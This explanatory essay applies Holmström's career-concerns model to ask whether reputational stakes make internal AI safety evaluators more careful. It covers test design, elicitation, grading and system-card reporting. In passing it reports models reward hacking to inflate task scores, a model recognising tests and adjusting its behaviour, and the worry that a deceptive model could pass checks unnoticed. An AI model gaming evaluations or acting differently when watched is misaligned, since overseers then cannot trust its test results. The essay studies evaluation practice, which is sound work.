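# Do reputational stakes make internal AI safety evaluators more careful? Holmström's career-concerns model applied to AI developers

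## What internal safety evaluators do and why their care is hard to see

An internal safety evaluator is an employee of an AI developer who tests the company's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. She might check whether a new model can help an amateur grow a pathogen, or whether it gives harmful advice to a user in distress. The company uses her findings to decide whether to release the model and what restrictions to put on it. It then publishes the results, usually in a document called a system card.

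Managers, regulators and customers read an evaluator's results, but few of them see how she got them, so few can tell whether she worked carefully. Economists have studied the same problem in many other jobs. Bengt Holmström showed in his career-concerns model that a worker with no bonus may still work hard, because good results today raise other people's opinion of her ability and therefore her future pay. Whether this happens among AI safety evaluators depends on what their work involves and how much of it others can see.

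Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which recommends how to design, run and report these tests, uses "safety eval" to mean a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to a test of specific capabilities. Developers also run capability tests to learn whether a model could do something dangerous, and their system cards cover both kinds. With both, evaluators face the difficulty that, in Anthropic's words, "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

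### From a danger to a published result

Suppose an evaluator has to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. She starts from a threat model, an account of how a particular ability could lead to a particular severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes OpenAI's rule that it tracks a category of danger only if someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm. For biology, OpenAI divides the process of creating a threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and tests whether a model can supply critical information at each. Care already matters here, because the evaluator can either accept the threat model as it is or ask laboratory scientists where most amateurs fail. Suppose they tell her it is in troubleshooting, working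 out why an experiment failed.

She now needs tasks and a grader, the person or program that decides whether an answer passes. Multiple-choice questions take the least work, but Batalis, a biochemist who writes on AI and biology, explains what they miss in *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026). She asks readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, then to pick it from four cities. Both questions test geography, but they yield different evidence. Batalis also points out that a model may spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols, but this isn't direct evidence that it can help a user rescue a failed experiment. To test the second ability, the evaluator must work with experts to write realistic failures, and decide what counts as useful help. Anthropic's engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, sets a demanding standard for such tasks: two experts working independently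 should reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes.

Building and running an evaluation takes time. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that eight people spent six months, about two person-years of work, building BBQ, a test for social bias. One of Anthropic's best engineers then needed an uninterrupted week to get BBQ running on the company's models.

The next job is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) addresses outside testers, but internal evaluators face the same choices. One is the harness, the set of prompts, tools, memory and retry rules around the model. A model that fails a long task in a simple harness may finish it in one that saves its progress and repeats failed steps. Another is the token budget, which limits how much text the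 model can read and write. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget on its simulated hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI advises evaluators to report such a result only as a lower bound.

Even the number of attempts can determine what an evaluator reports. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, an evaluator who runs the task once will usually report that the model cannot do it, even though fifty tries would have a 92% chance of producing at least one success.

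Then she scores the answers. If she is careful, she also reads the transcripts, the full records of what the model did. Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, an ordinary capability test on which Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. A researcher looked into it and found a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", along with ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After the researcher's fixes, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

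Checking can also lower a result. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut without doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

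After a model's tests are scored, its developer has to judge how dangerous the model is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had passed the first threshold but not the second. It released Fable 5.1 for general use with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, and gave only vetted users direct access to the less restricted Mythos 5.1. A finding at this stage can also lead the developer to change the model. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside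 tester SecureBio, describes an early variant that rarely refused requests in one biological misuse test when its system-level filters were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them.

The system card comes last. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards. Most people see only a few ratings from that work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), which takes a minute to read, reported ratings of "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for both biology and chemistry and AI self-improvement.

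### Why a thin test looks like a thorough one

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* is a checklist for researchers who study how AI affects users' wellbeing, but most of the faults it lists would also undermine a biology test. In a careless evaluation, nobody compares the automated grader's verdicts with those of human experts, the pass criteria are vague for borderline cases, or a model grades its own answers. The prompts may be single questions even when the risk builds up over a long conversation. The sample may also be too small. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and 1,000 for simple ones.

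An evaluation with all these faults still produces a score, sometimes a very good one. BBQ rates bias from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, and the team was pleased. Then a colleague who had helped to develop BBQ asked whether anyone had run a simple control to see if the models were answering the questions at all. They weren't, and Anthropic wrote that the results were "technically unbiased" but "completely useless". The team had put a week of engineering into the test but left out one small check, and the omission did not show in the score.

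Broken safety tests are especially easy to miss because a low score is often the reassuring result. Anthropic warns that when an advanced model fails every one of many trials of a task, the task is most likely broken. On a test of weapon-making ability, failure in every trial is also the result the company hopes for.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 new models have a certain dangerous ability. A thorough test detects it in 90% of the models that have it, a thin test detects it in 30%, and neither raises false alarms. Over 100 models, the thorough evaluator reports "nothing found" 82 times and her careless colleague does so 94 times. A reader with one clean report could not confidently tell which of them wrote it. Yet 2 of the 82 models the thorough evaluator cleared have the dangerous ability, compared with 14 of the 94 her colleague cleared.

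Missing a harmful capability is weak evidence that an evaluator was careless, because even the best tests can miss one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

Fuller reporting would help, up to a point. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers publish safety results with too little detail. But a long methods section can describe a poor test, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for published results, warns that developers may wrongly present complete documentation as proof of rigour. Developers also withhold some information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help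 malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Readers also can't easily use one company's scores to check another's. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, note that companies often test different things, and may use different versions, tools or settings even when they report the same benchmark.

Expert readers can notice when a system card leaves out an analysis, as cheema (2026) did with the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests, Anthropic had found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. cheema objected that the card gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result. Careless work within a published analysis is much harder to spot. After reading the Claude 4 system card,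 the blogger nostalgebraist raised the general worry in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, asking whether a company that had released a deceptive model, wrongly believing its checks to be sufficient, would have published much the same card.

Good work can be just as hard to see. After publishing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its method for catching unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a web-search test. The new method flagged 11 cases. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved 8, so the published score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

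### Moral hazard

Economists call this situation moral hazard. A worker chooses how much effort to make, the effort is a burden to her, and her employer cannot observe it. For an evaluator, effort means how thoroughly she designs, runs and checks her tests. Her ability is how good she is at the work, apart from how hard she tries.

Suppose an evaluator's biology results are due in the morning. The score is reassuringly low, but she has not read 300 of the transcripts, and reading them would take all night. If she finds a broken grader, the company may avoid a bad release decision. If she goes home, probably nobody will ever know she left them unread, and her salary is the same either way.

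Paying the evaluator by results would not obviously help. A bonus for each danger she finds would encourage false alarms, while a bonus for clean results would encourage superficial tests. The company wants to pay for care but has no good way to measure it.

Managers can partly observe how carefully an evaluator works, since colleagues share code and data. A manager can open the transcripts, and Anthropic has built tools for reading them and does not take a score at face value until someone has looked into the details. But whoever looks into the details also chooses how hard to look, and to be sure that a test was thorough, the manager would have to redo a good part of it. Many evaluators presumably took the job because the dangers worry them, and they would do much of the work carefully whatever anyone thought of them. Moral hazard can still affect the last stretch of effort, when the evaluator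 is tired and has another test to run.

Reputation might supply the missing incentive. The evaluator's managers, possible future employers and fellow researchers judge her ability by the results they can see, and their judgment affects her later pay and opportunities. Her reputational stake is how much those future rewards change when their estimate of her ability changes by one unit. No published study seems to have measured whether a larger stake makes internal safety evaluators test more carefully, so an answer has to come from theory and from professions such as auditing, where people also vouch for things that others cannot easily check.

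Whether an evaluator's concern for her reputation makes her more careful is a separate question from whether a developer's concern for its own makes it invest in safety. A developer that fears a scandal may hire more evaluators, buy them more computing time or let outsiders in. Anthropic, for example, cites a wish to be publicly accountable as a reason for giving METR's staff employee-like access. Such decisions determine what an evaluator has to work with, but not whether she reads the 300 transcripts. A company with a great deal to lose may employ evaluators who are unknown outside it and gain little from an extra night's work. An evaluator who hopes to be hired elsewhere for her rigour may test more thoroughly than her employer requires. The two interests can even conflict, since the discovery that makes her reputation may also delay her employer's release.

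## The Holmström result, step by step

### Fama's claim

The managers of a large company run a business that mostly belongs to other people. Its shareholders usually spread their money over many firms and have little reason to watch any one closely, so a manager might expect to get away with slacking. Fama (1980), in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that concern for future pay would often stop him. Employers judge a manager's talent by his past successes and failures and set his later wages accordingly, so slacking may not lower his pay this year, but it will in later years. Fama thought much the same of outside auditors, whose welfare depends largely on their reputation.

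Fama called these later adjustments "ex post settling up". Settling up is full when a manager whose slacking costs the firm $1,000 expects to lose at least $1,000 in later pay, so he gains nothing by slacking. Fama named three conditions that together guarantee full settling up. First, employers must be unsure of the manager's talent and tastes, which may change, and must judge them partly from his performance. Second, they must use that information rationally. Third, the changes in his pay must be large enough to cancel the temptation to slack. Fama conceded that the third condition, stated this generally, "amounts to assuming the desired result", so he gave examples in which it holds.

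In one example, a manager's productivity drifts at random from year to year, employers measure it with some error, and interest rates are zero. Employers set each year's wage at a weighted average of his past measured output, with the most weight on recent years. If this year's output has a weight of one half in next year's wage, it has a weight of a quarter in the wage after that, an eighth in the next, and so on, and these weights add up to one. So if he slacks and produces $1,000 less this year, he loses $500 next year, $250 the year after, and so on, until his losses add up to the whole $1,000.

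Noisier measurement slows settling up. If this year's output has a weight of only a tenth in next year's wage, a manager with ten years left to work will repay only about 65% of what his slacking cost. Fama recognised that working lives are finite and did not claim that settling up is always full. He also thought it could be more than full. He pointed out that young economists can easily imagine a better article adding more to the value of their reputations than to the value of the work to its publisher.

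Fama did not explicitly model how much effort a manager would choose. Holmström did so in a 1982 paper, reprinted in a journal in 1999, and found that Fama's conclusion holds only under narrow conditions.

### Two years of an evaluator's career

The simplest version of the model has two periods. Holmström wrote about managers, but take an evaluator who works for two years. At the end of the first, people in her field see a result, y:

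y = θ + a + ε

Here θ is her ability, a is her effort, and ε is noise, meaning luck and anything else outside her control. Her visible record, y, is how good her work looks to the people who judge it. Economists call those people the market, but "audience" describes them better for an evaluator.

Before she starts, the audience expects her ability to be m, the average for people like her. Ability has variance σθ² around that average, which is large if evaluators differ widely. Noise has mean zero and variance σε². Ability and noise are independent, and each follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Acemoglu (2024), in *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, explains that everyone, including the worker, starts with the same beliefs about her ability and sees the result, but only she sees her effort. Jiang, in *Models of agency problems*, notes that without the assumption that she knows no more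 about her ability than others do, the version with many periods would be intractable.

In the first year she receives a fixed salary, and her employer cannot offer a bonus that depends on y. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) describes performance as something everyone can observe but nobody can specify in advance in a contract. Safety testing plausibly fits this description, since an expert may recognise a good biology test without being able to write a legal definition of one.

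In the second year employers compete for her and pay what they expect her to produce. There is no third year, so she has no reason to build a reputation and they expect no effort from her. Her pay therefore equals their estimate of her ability. In longer models, such as the one in *Career concerns with exponential learning* (2017), pay also depends on how much effort employers expect.

"No effort" can still include some work. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes work as costly to the worker "at least beyond some base level". So a is best read as effort above that base, which she would skip if nobody's opinion mattered to her. For many evaluators, that may be only the last 300 transcripts.

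After the first year, the audience has to work back from her result to her ability. It cannot see her effort, so it subtracts the amount it expects, a*. What remains is a mixture of ability and luck, and the standard statistical rule for separating them gives:

estimated ability = m + ρ(y − a* − m), where ρ = σθ² / (σθ² + σε²)

The fraction ρ measures how much her record reveals about her ability. It is the share of any surprise in her result that the audience attributes to ability. Suppose her result, after the subtraction, is one unit above average. If ability and noise have equal variances, the audience raises its estimate of her ability by half a unit. If noise has four times the variance of ability, the audience raises its estimate by a fifth of a unit, because it attributes most of the surprise to luck.

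Now consider how much effort she should make. One more unit raises y by one unit, which raises the audience's estimate by ρ. Each unit of that estimate is worth R, her reputational stake, so she gains Rρ next year. A reward next year is worth less to her than the same reward today, and the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, converts one into the other. She keeps adding effort until the next unit would cost her more than it brings, which happens when:

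marginal cost of effort = Rδσθ² / (σθ² + σε²)

In Holmström's model, R is 1 because competing employers pay a worker exactly what they expect her to produce. Letting R take other values extends the formula to promotions, job offers, standing among researchers and any other benefit of a good reputation.

### Why she cannot fool the audience and still cannot slack

Suppose effort a costs her a²/2, so its marginal cost is a. Let δ be 0.9, R be 1, and the variances of ability and noise each be 1. Her effort is then 0.9 × 1/2, or 0.45.

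The audience can do the same calculation, so it expects effort of 0.45 and subtracts that from her result. On average, its estimate of her ability ends up at m, where it began, and her extra work does not improve her reputation.

She would be worse off if she stopped making an effort. The audience couldn't see that she had stopped, so it would still subtract 0.45. On average, its estimate of her ability would fall 0.225 below m. She would lose about 0.20 in today's terms and save only about 0.10 in effort. Working twice as hard as expected would also leave her worse off, because she would gain about 0.20 but lose 0.30 to the extra effort. Holmström compared her position to a rat race, in which she has to keep working just to avoid falling behind.

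She and the audience could not settle on low effort either. If the audience expected no effort at all, she would still choose 0.45, because an extra unit of effort raises its estimate by ρ whatever it expects. The audience would soon learn to expect more, and its expectations would match her behaviour only at 0.45.

When outsiders understand the work poorly, they may be wrong about how much care evaluators normally take. They will then misjudge the evaluators' ability, but in this model the mistake doesn't change the evaluators' incentive to be careful. Evaluators only need to believe that a better result will improve outsiders' opinion of them.

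Jiang compares the outcome with two benchmarks. Effort would be 1 if someone could observe it and set it at the efficient level, which best balances its cost against the output it produces. Effort would be 0 if everyone already knew the evaluator's ability, because a good result could not change anyone's mind about her. In this example, reputation therefore raises her effort to a little less than half the efficient level.

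### How stakes and informativeness reinforce each other

The formula multiplies R by ρ. Keeping δ at 0.9 and the variance of ability at 1, the evaluator chooses these amounts of effort:

| Reputational stake | Effort when noise variance is 1 | Effort when noise variance is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| R = 2 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

Doubling her stake adds 0.45 to her effort when her record is fairly informative, but only 0.18 when it is mostly luck. Cutting the noise variance from 4 to 1 adds 0.27 when R is 1 and 0.54 when R is 2. In this model, reputational stakes and informativeness are therefore complements, meaning that more of one raises the return to the other.

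Career concerns produce no effort when either R or ρ is zero, however large the other one is. A developer that makes its evaluators' reputations matter more, perhaps by promoting the ones with the best records, will get little extra care if those records mostly reflect which models the evaluators happened to test. A developer that publishes very informative records will also get little extra care if nobody rewards evaluators for good ones.

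Strictly, R and ρ multiply the reward for an extra unit of effort, not effort itself. Effort follows exactly the same pattern here because its marginal cost rises in a straight line. An evaluator who already works every hour she can would not respond to a higher stake, even if her record were perfectly informative.

The model also uses the same R for good and bad news. Stratton (2026), in *Motivation Under Monopsony*, shows that this depends on a competitive labour market. A worker with no outside offer cannot bargain for a raise after a good year, but her employer can still threaten to dismiss her after a bad one. In Stratton's simplest example, a worker's pay falls by the full amount of any bad news about her ability but rises with good news only if an outside offer arrives.

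Suppose the evaluator has a one-in-five chance of such an offer, and her current pay equals what her employer expects her to produce. Good and bad surprises are equally likely, so R equals 1 in half of cases and averages 0.2 in the other half, which gives an overall average of 0.6. With equal variances, her effort falls from 0.45 to 0.27. Stratton concludes that workers in this position aim for acceptable results rather than exceptional ones, and that those closest to dismissal try hardest. An evaluator with these incentives might fix the errors that would embarrass her but skip the extra checks that would make a test excellent.

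### When effort does more in able hands

Effort and ability can also be complements, which has quite different consequences. Holmström's equation adds them together, so an hour of work improves the result by the same amount whoever does it. In many jobs, an hour of work improves the result more when a more able person does it. For example, a biologist who spends the night reading transcripts will probably notice more than a novice would.

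Dewatripont and colleagues point out that such complementarity can lead to several equilibria, meaning several levels of effort at which the audience's expectations match the worker's behaviour. This happens, for example, if we replace the sum of ability and effort with their product, so that y = θa + ε, set average ability to 2, and keep R at 1, δ at 0.9 and both variances at 1. If the audience expects no effort, it believes that results are pure noise and ignores them, so the evaluator has no reason to make an effort. If it expects effort of about 0.89, it believes that results reveal a good deal about her ability and uses them to judge it, so her best response is to make that effort.

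The equilibrium with no effort is fragile in this example, because if the audience expected even a little effort, the evaluator would make more than that. Still, it shows how two developers with similar evaluators and similar pay could end up with different standards of care. How much results reveal about ability would depend partly on what people expect of one another, whereas in Holmström's additive model it depends only on how much ability and luck vary.

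Stakes and informativeness are complements even in the additive model, which has only one equilibrium. This is the complementarity that matters for whether reputational stakes make evaluators more careful.

### Over a whole career

A longer career raises the evaluator's first-year effort considerably. Suppose her ability never changes, she expects to keep working indefinitely, and the other figures stay the same, with R and both variances at 1. Her first result now affects her pay in every later year. It has a weight of one half in the audience's next estimate of her ability, a third in the one after that, then a quarter, and so on. The discounted sum of these effects gives a first-year effort of 1.56, more than three times the figure in the two-period model and well above the efficient level of 1.

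Her effort then declines, approaching zero over time. It is 0.80 in the fifth year, 0.53 in the tenth and 0.32 in the twentieth. By her twentieth year the audience has nineteen earlier results to go on, and one more hardly changes its opinion.

Holmström thought the high early figure matched everyday experience, including his own, of how hard people work when they are young. He cited one study of productivity by age in support but admitted that its evidence was not overwhelming.

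The evaluator's effort persists if her ability keeps changing. Suppose each year adds a random shock to her ability, for better or worse. This is plausible in AI safety, where someone very good at testing chatbots may be mediocre at testing agents that run for days. Her old results go out of date, so the audience always has something new to learn about her. Eventually the uncertainty that each shock adds equals the uncertainty that each new result removes, and her effort settles at a constant, or stationary, level.

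At that point the audience forms each new estimate by giving a weight of μ to its old one and 1 − μ to her latest result. A unit of effort this year therefore raises its estimate by 1 − μ next year, by μ(1 − μ) the year after, by μ²(1 − μ) the year after that, and so on. These are the same shrinking shares as in Fama's example, except that she now discounts the later ones. With R at 1, they add up to:

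marginal cost of effort = δ(1 − μ) / (1 − δμ)

The weight μ depends on r, the variance of the yearly shocks to ability divided by the variance of the noise:

μ = 1 + r/2 − √(r²/4 + r)

When shocks and noise have equal variances, μ is about 0.38, and with δ at 0.9 her stationary effort is about 0.85. If the variance of the shocks is only a hundredth that of the noise, μ rises to about 0.90 and her effort falls to about 0.46. The audience still eventually gives her full credit for this year's work, but much of that credit comes later, so she values it less.

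### How far Fama was right

Holmström showed in his Proposition 1 that stationary effort never exceeds the efficient level. It equals that level if the worker values future pay as highly as present pay (δ = 1) and there is at least some noise and some change in ability. Otherwise, it gets closer to the efficient level as the worker becomes more patient, her ability more changeable and her results less noisy.

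Fama's conclusion holds when δ is 1. The shares add up to one, as they did in his example with zero interest rates, so the worker eventually loses in wages the full value of any output lost to slacking. Holmström found it striking that even the slightest change in ability over time is enough to produce this result, although effort fades to nothing when ability doesn't change at all. This jump disappears if workers are even slightly impatient. With δ at 0.9 and ability shocks with a ten-thousandth of the variance of the noise, stationary effort is only about 0.08.

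Holmström rejected Fama's conclusion as a general rule for several reasons. Most people are somewhat impatient, and they dislike risk. A worker whose income depends on her reputation bears all the risk of bad luck, and she and her employer would both prefer a contract that protected her from some of it. Reputation's effect on effort also takes time to reach its stationary level. Until then, newcomers will usually work too hard, though someone whose ability the audience already knows unusually well would start by working too little.

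The efficiency result also requires the effects of ability and effort on output to be additive. In one of Holmström's counterexamples they multiply, and workers with high reputations work too hard while those with low reputations put in too little effort. In another, employers give the most important jobs to the workers they rate highest. A small gain in reputation can then bring a reward out of proportion to the work that earned it, much as students may study hard for grades even if studying produces nothing of value. In a separate model in the same paper, career concerns distort which risks managers take.

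Jiang goes further in lecture slides, telling students that Holmström showed Fama's argument to be incorrect. This is fair if Fama meant that reputation solves the problem in general, but Fama's and Holmström's views were closer than this suggests. Fama had already written that settling up might fall short, and Holmström agreed that it would be enough under the right conditions.

Proposition 1 also relies on R being 1. In the two-period example with a noise variance of 1, a stake above about 2.2 would push effort past the efficient level. In his Nobel lecture, Holmström accepted that career incentives can be too strong and lead employees into "wasteful pandering" to their superiors. He also expected career concerns to be more powerful inside firms than in markets, because employees usually know whom they must impress. He noted that firms can weaken such incentives by basing raises and promotions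 on seniority.

For an evaluator, the efficient level of effort may be higher than the model implies. In the model, that level balances the burden of her effort against the value of what she produces for her employer. If a missed danger would mainly hurt people outside the company, the level of care that is best for everyone could be well above 1, and an evaluator whose effort seems excessive given its value to her employer may still be doing too little for the public.

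### Five assumptions

Holmström's result applies to internal safety evaluators only if their work is enough like the job in the model. The comparison rests on five assumptions:

1. **Ability is uncertain.** If the audience already knows how good an evaluator is, σθ² is zero and so is her incentive, because the audience puts every surprise in her results down to luck. The same is true if it believes that all evaluators are equally able.

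2. **The evaluator chooses her effort.** Holmström's worker can always do a little more or a little less. An evaluator with a fixed deadline and a fixed computing budget may have much less choice, and colleagues may decide how thorough her test will be.

3. **Effort improves the visible record.** The equation y = θ + a + ε takes this for granted, since each unit of effort adds a full unit to what the audience sees. If a unit of care adds only a tenth as much, the incentive is only a tenth as strong. If care makes an evaluator's results look worse, a concern for her reputation will discourage it.

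4. **The record reaches the audience that rewards her.** *Self-Employment as a Signal* (2025) contrasts public records, such as a programmer's open-source contributions or a freelancer's ratings, with the day-to-day work inside firms, most of which outsiders never see. A system card that omits the names of the people who ran each test could improve the company's reputation without doing anything for theirs.

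5. **That audience rewards higher assessed ability.** R has to be greater than zero, and the reward has to be for skill at testing. If managers promote the evaluators who cause the fewest delays, an evaluator can have a great deal riding on their opinion and still gain nothing by reading the 300 transcripts.

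## Whether careful testing improves the visible record

In Holmström's equation, extra effort always makes a worker's results look better. An evaluator can't count on this. If she reads the 300 transcripts and finds a broken grader, she will have to fix it and rerun the test, which may delay the release by a week. Her reputation will improve with anyone who judges her by the problems she catches, but it may suffer with anyone who judges her by whether she finishes on time.

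### When effort pays off in reputation

Dewatripont and colleagues worked out the incentive to work harder for records of almost any kind, including ones that effort makes worse. Each result the evaluator might produce would leave the audience with some estimate of her ability. If she works slightly harder, some results become more likely and others less likely. Her incentive is the change in each result's probability times the estimate that result would produce, added up over all possible results.

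In equilibrium, this incentive equals the cost of a little more effort:

cov(θ, fₐ/f) = marginal cost of effort

Here f is the probability of a result, and fₐ is how fast that probability rises as she works harder. The likelihood ratio, fₐ/f, is positive for results that effort makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. The covariance, cov, is positive if two quantities tend to be high together, so reputation encourages effort if working harder makes her results look more like an able evaluator's. If working harder makes them look more like a poor evaluator's, the covariance is negative and reputation discourages effort.

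In Holmström's additive model, the likelihood ratio is (θ − m + ε) / (σθ² + σε²), and its covariance with θ is ρ. Multiplying ρ by the stake R, and by δ for the year's delay, gives the formula for the evaluator's two-year career.

A developer can use the same reasoning to decide whether to publish an additional figure about her work. Dewatripont and colleagues prove that publishing it strengthens her incentive to make an effort in two cases. Given what the audience already knows, either a high figure is good news about her ability and effort raises the figure, or a high figure is bad news and effort lowers it. If effort moves the figure in the direction that counts against her, publishing it weakens her incentive.

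More information about an evaluator can make her less careful. Suppose a developer publishes her past research record, which she can no longer change, and this halves the variance in the audience's beliefs about her ability. The audience then relies less on her new results, and her effort in the two-year example falls from 0.45 to 0.30. If the developer instead publishes details of her bad luck, such as a computing fault that spoiled part of a test, and this halves the noise variance, her effort rises from 0.45 to 0.60.

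Dewatripont and colleagues also describe a worker who operates a machine. Nobody can observe what he produces, but he likes work up to a point, so he works that much. His employer then starts to publish the condition of the machine. Skilled operators keep their machines in better condition, but every hour of use wears a machine out. The worker therefore cuts his hours below what he would like, hoping that people will attribute the machine's good condition to his skill.

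### Problems found, models cleared and failures after release

An audience might judge a safety evaluator by the problems she finds, by the models she clears on schedule, or by what goes wrong after release. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 models have a dangerous ability. We now also assume that every danger an evaluator misses eventually causes a visible failure.

| Record over 100 models | Thorough evaluator | Careless evaluator | How care makes her look |
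|---|---|---|---|
| Problems found | 18 | 6 | Better |
| Models cleared on schedule | 82 at most | 94 at most | Worse, if the audience takes speed as a sign of ability |
| Failures after release | 2 | 14 | Better |

Finding problems is the most direct evidence of a good test, but outsiders may never hear of a problem that the developer fixes before release. Careful checking can also make a problem look smaller, as it did when METR halved its estimate for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who had skipped that check would have had a more alarming result to show, and an audience that only counted alarming results would give her more credit for less careful work.

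Clearing models on schedule is a harder case because the schedule can discourage care. In this example, the number of models an evaluator clears is 100 minus the number of problems she finds. An audience that understood testing would be suspicious of someone who cleared nearly everything, which would encourage care. But able evaluators probably build tests faster, so finishing on time is a sign of ability, and each extra check takes time. The deadline plays the same role here as the machine in the earlier example.

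Care doesn't always cause delay, since an evaluator who checks her grader in the first week may avoid a crisis in the last. But when the results are due in the morning and she still has 300 transcripts to read, she can't read them all carefully and finish on time.

Thorough evaluators have fewer failures after release, so judging them on those failures rewards care. The audience sees such failures only for models that the developer releases. Milbourn, Shockley and Thakor (2001), in *Managerial career concerns and investments in information*, studied managers who similarly choose how much to learn about a project before investing in it. When outsiders can observe payoffs only on accepted projects, managers who care about their reputations acquire more information than is efficient, because it gives them some control over how they will look later.

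The parallel with evaluators is loose, because a manager in that model shows his ability by having good projects available, not by testing them well. The model still suggests that if people judge an evaluator only by failures, she might test more thoroughly than her employer would like, which might be good for the public.

### When higher stakes reduce care

A small change to Holmström's equation allows care to count for or against the evaluator:

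z = θ + sa + ε

Her record is now z, and s is the effect of a unit of care on it. Care improves the record when s is +1, as it does when the audience counts the problems she finds, and worsens it when s is −1, as it can when the audience judges her on whether she keeps to the schedule.

Suppose she takes some pride in her work and would choose a care level of 1 if nobody's opinion mattered. Doing more or less than this costs her (a − 1)²/2, in tiredness or in guilt. With δ at 0.9 and both variances at 1, she chooses:

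a = 1 + 0.45sR

| Reputational stake | Care when s = +1 | Care when s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| R = 2 | 1.90 | 0.10 |

If careful testing makes the evaluator's visible record worse, doubling her reputational stake cuts her care from 0.55 to 0.10. At a stake of about 2.2 she would take no care, although she would take a good deal if nobody observed her record.

As in Holmström's original model, the evaluator doesn't fool anyone, because the audience expects her to cut corners and allows for it. But if she tested as carefully as she prefers, the audience would mistake her extra care for a lack of ability.

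A more informative record now makes the evaluator less careful. Raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 would raise her care from 0.55 to 0.82 when R is 1, and from 0.10 to 0.64 when R is 2. Stakes and informativeness are still complements, but now each makes the other reduce her care more.

A second record can reverse the loss of care caused by a schedule record. Suppose the audience sees a schedule record with s at −1 and a problems-found record with s at +1, each with independent noise. The audience gives them equal weight, so the evaluator gains as much on one record by taking more care as she loses on the other, and her care returns to 1. A developer that already judges evaluators by their punctuality can therefore increase their care by also recording what they find. A developer that judges them only by what they find would reduce their care from 1.45 to 1 if it began to publish how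 often they were late.

### Rare failures and unequal models

Failures after release may reward care, but they are rare, and the audience learns much less about an evaluator from their absence than from a failure. Suppose that 1% of the models an able evaluator clears later fail, compared with 3% for a less able one, and that the audience initially thinks there is a 50% chance that she is able. Ten models without a failure would raise that chance to only 55%, while a failure on her first model would cut it from 50% to 25%.

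Now suppose that leaving the 300 transcripts unread raises the chance of a failure by one percentage point. The audience will put the chance that she is able at 25% if the model fails and at about 50.5% if it doesn't, so skipping the transcripts lowers her reputation by about a quarter of a percentage point on average. If being known for certain to be able is worth $200,000 more to her than being known for certain not to be, that loss is worth about $510. This may be enough to make her spend a night reading them. But her manager will know in the morning if she is late, whereas the model will probably never fail.

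Models also differ in how dangerous they are, so the number of problems an evaluator finds depends partly on which model she tested. Her audience could allow for this if it knew how many problems colleagues had found in the same model. Yildirim (2026), in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns*, shows that such comparisons have a drawback when workers' talents are correlated. A colleague's output provides a benchmark for a worker's effort, but it is also evidence about her talent, so her own results affect her reputation less. An employer that rates its workers confidentially does better to withhold some of this information.

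Managers may make the record less informative by giving the most dangerous models to the best evaluators. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a teaching text, includes an exercise in which a worker's ability and luck are correlated. Suppose the audience judges an evaluator by how few failures she has, luck has four times the variance of ability, and the correlation between the two is −0.5 because the ablest people get the worst models. The effects of her skill and her difficult assignments then cancel out exactly, so the audience learns nothing about her ability from the record and she has no reputational incentive to be careful. If the correlation were even more negative, a clean record would suggest a weak evaluator with easy assignments, and care would hurt her reputation. An audience that knew how managers assigned the models could correct for this, but outsiders would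 rarely know.

### Models that recognise tests

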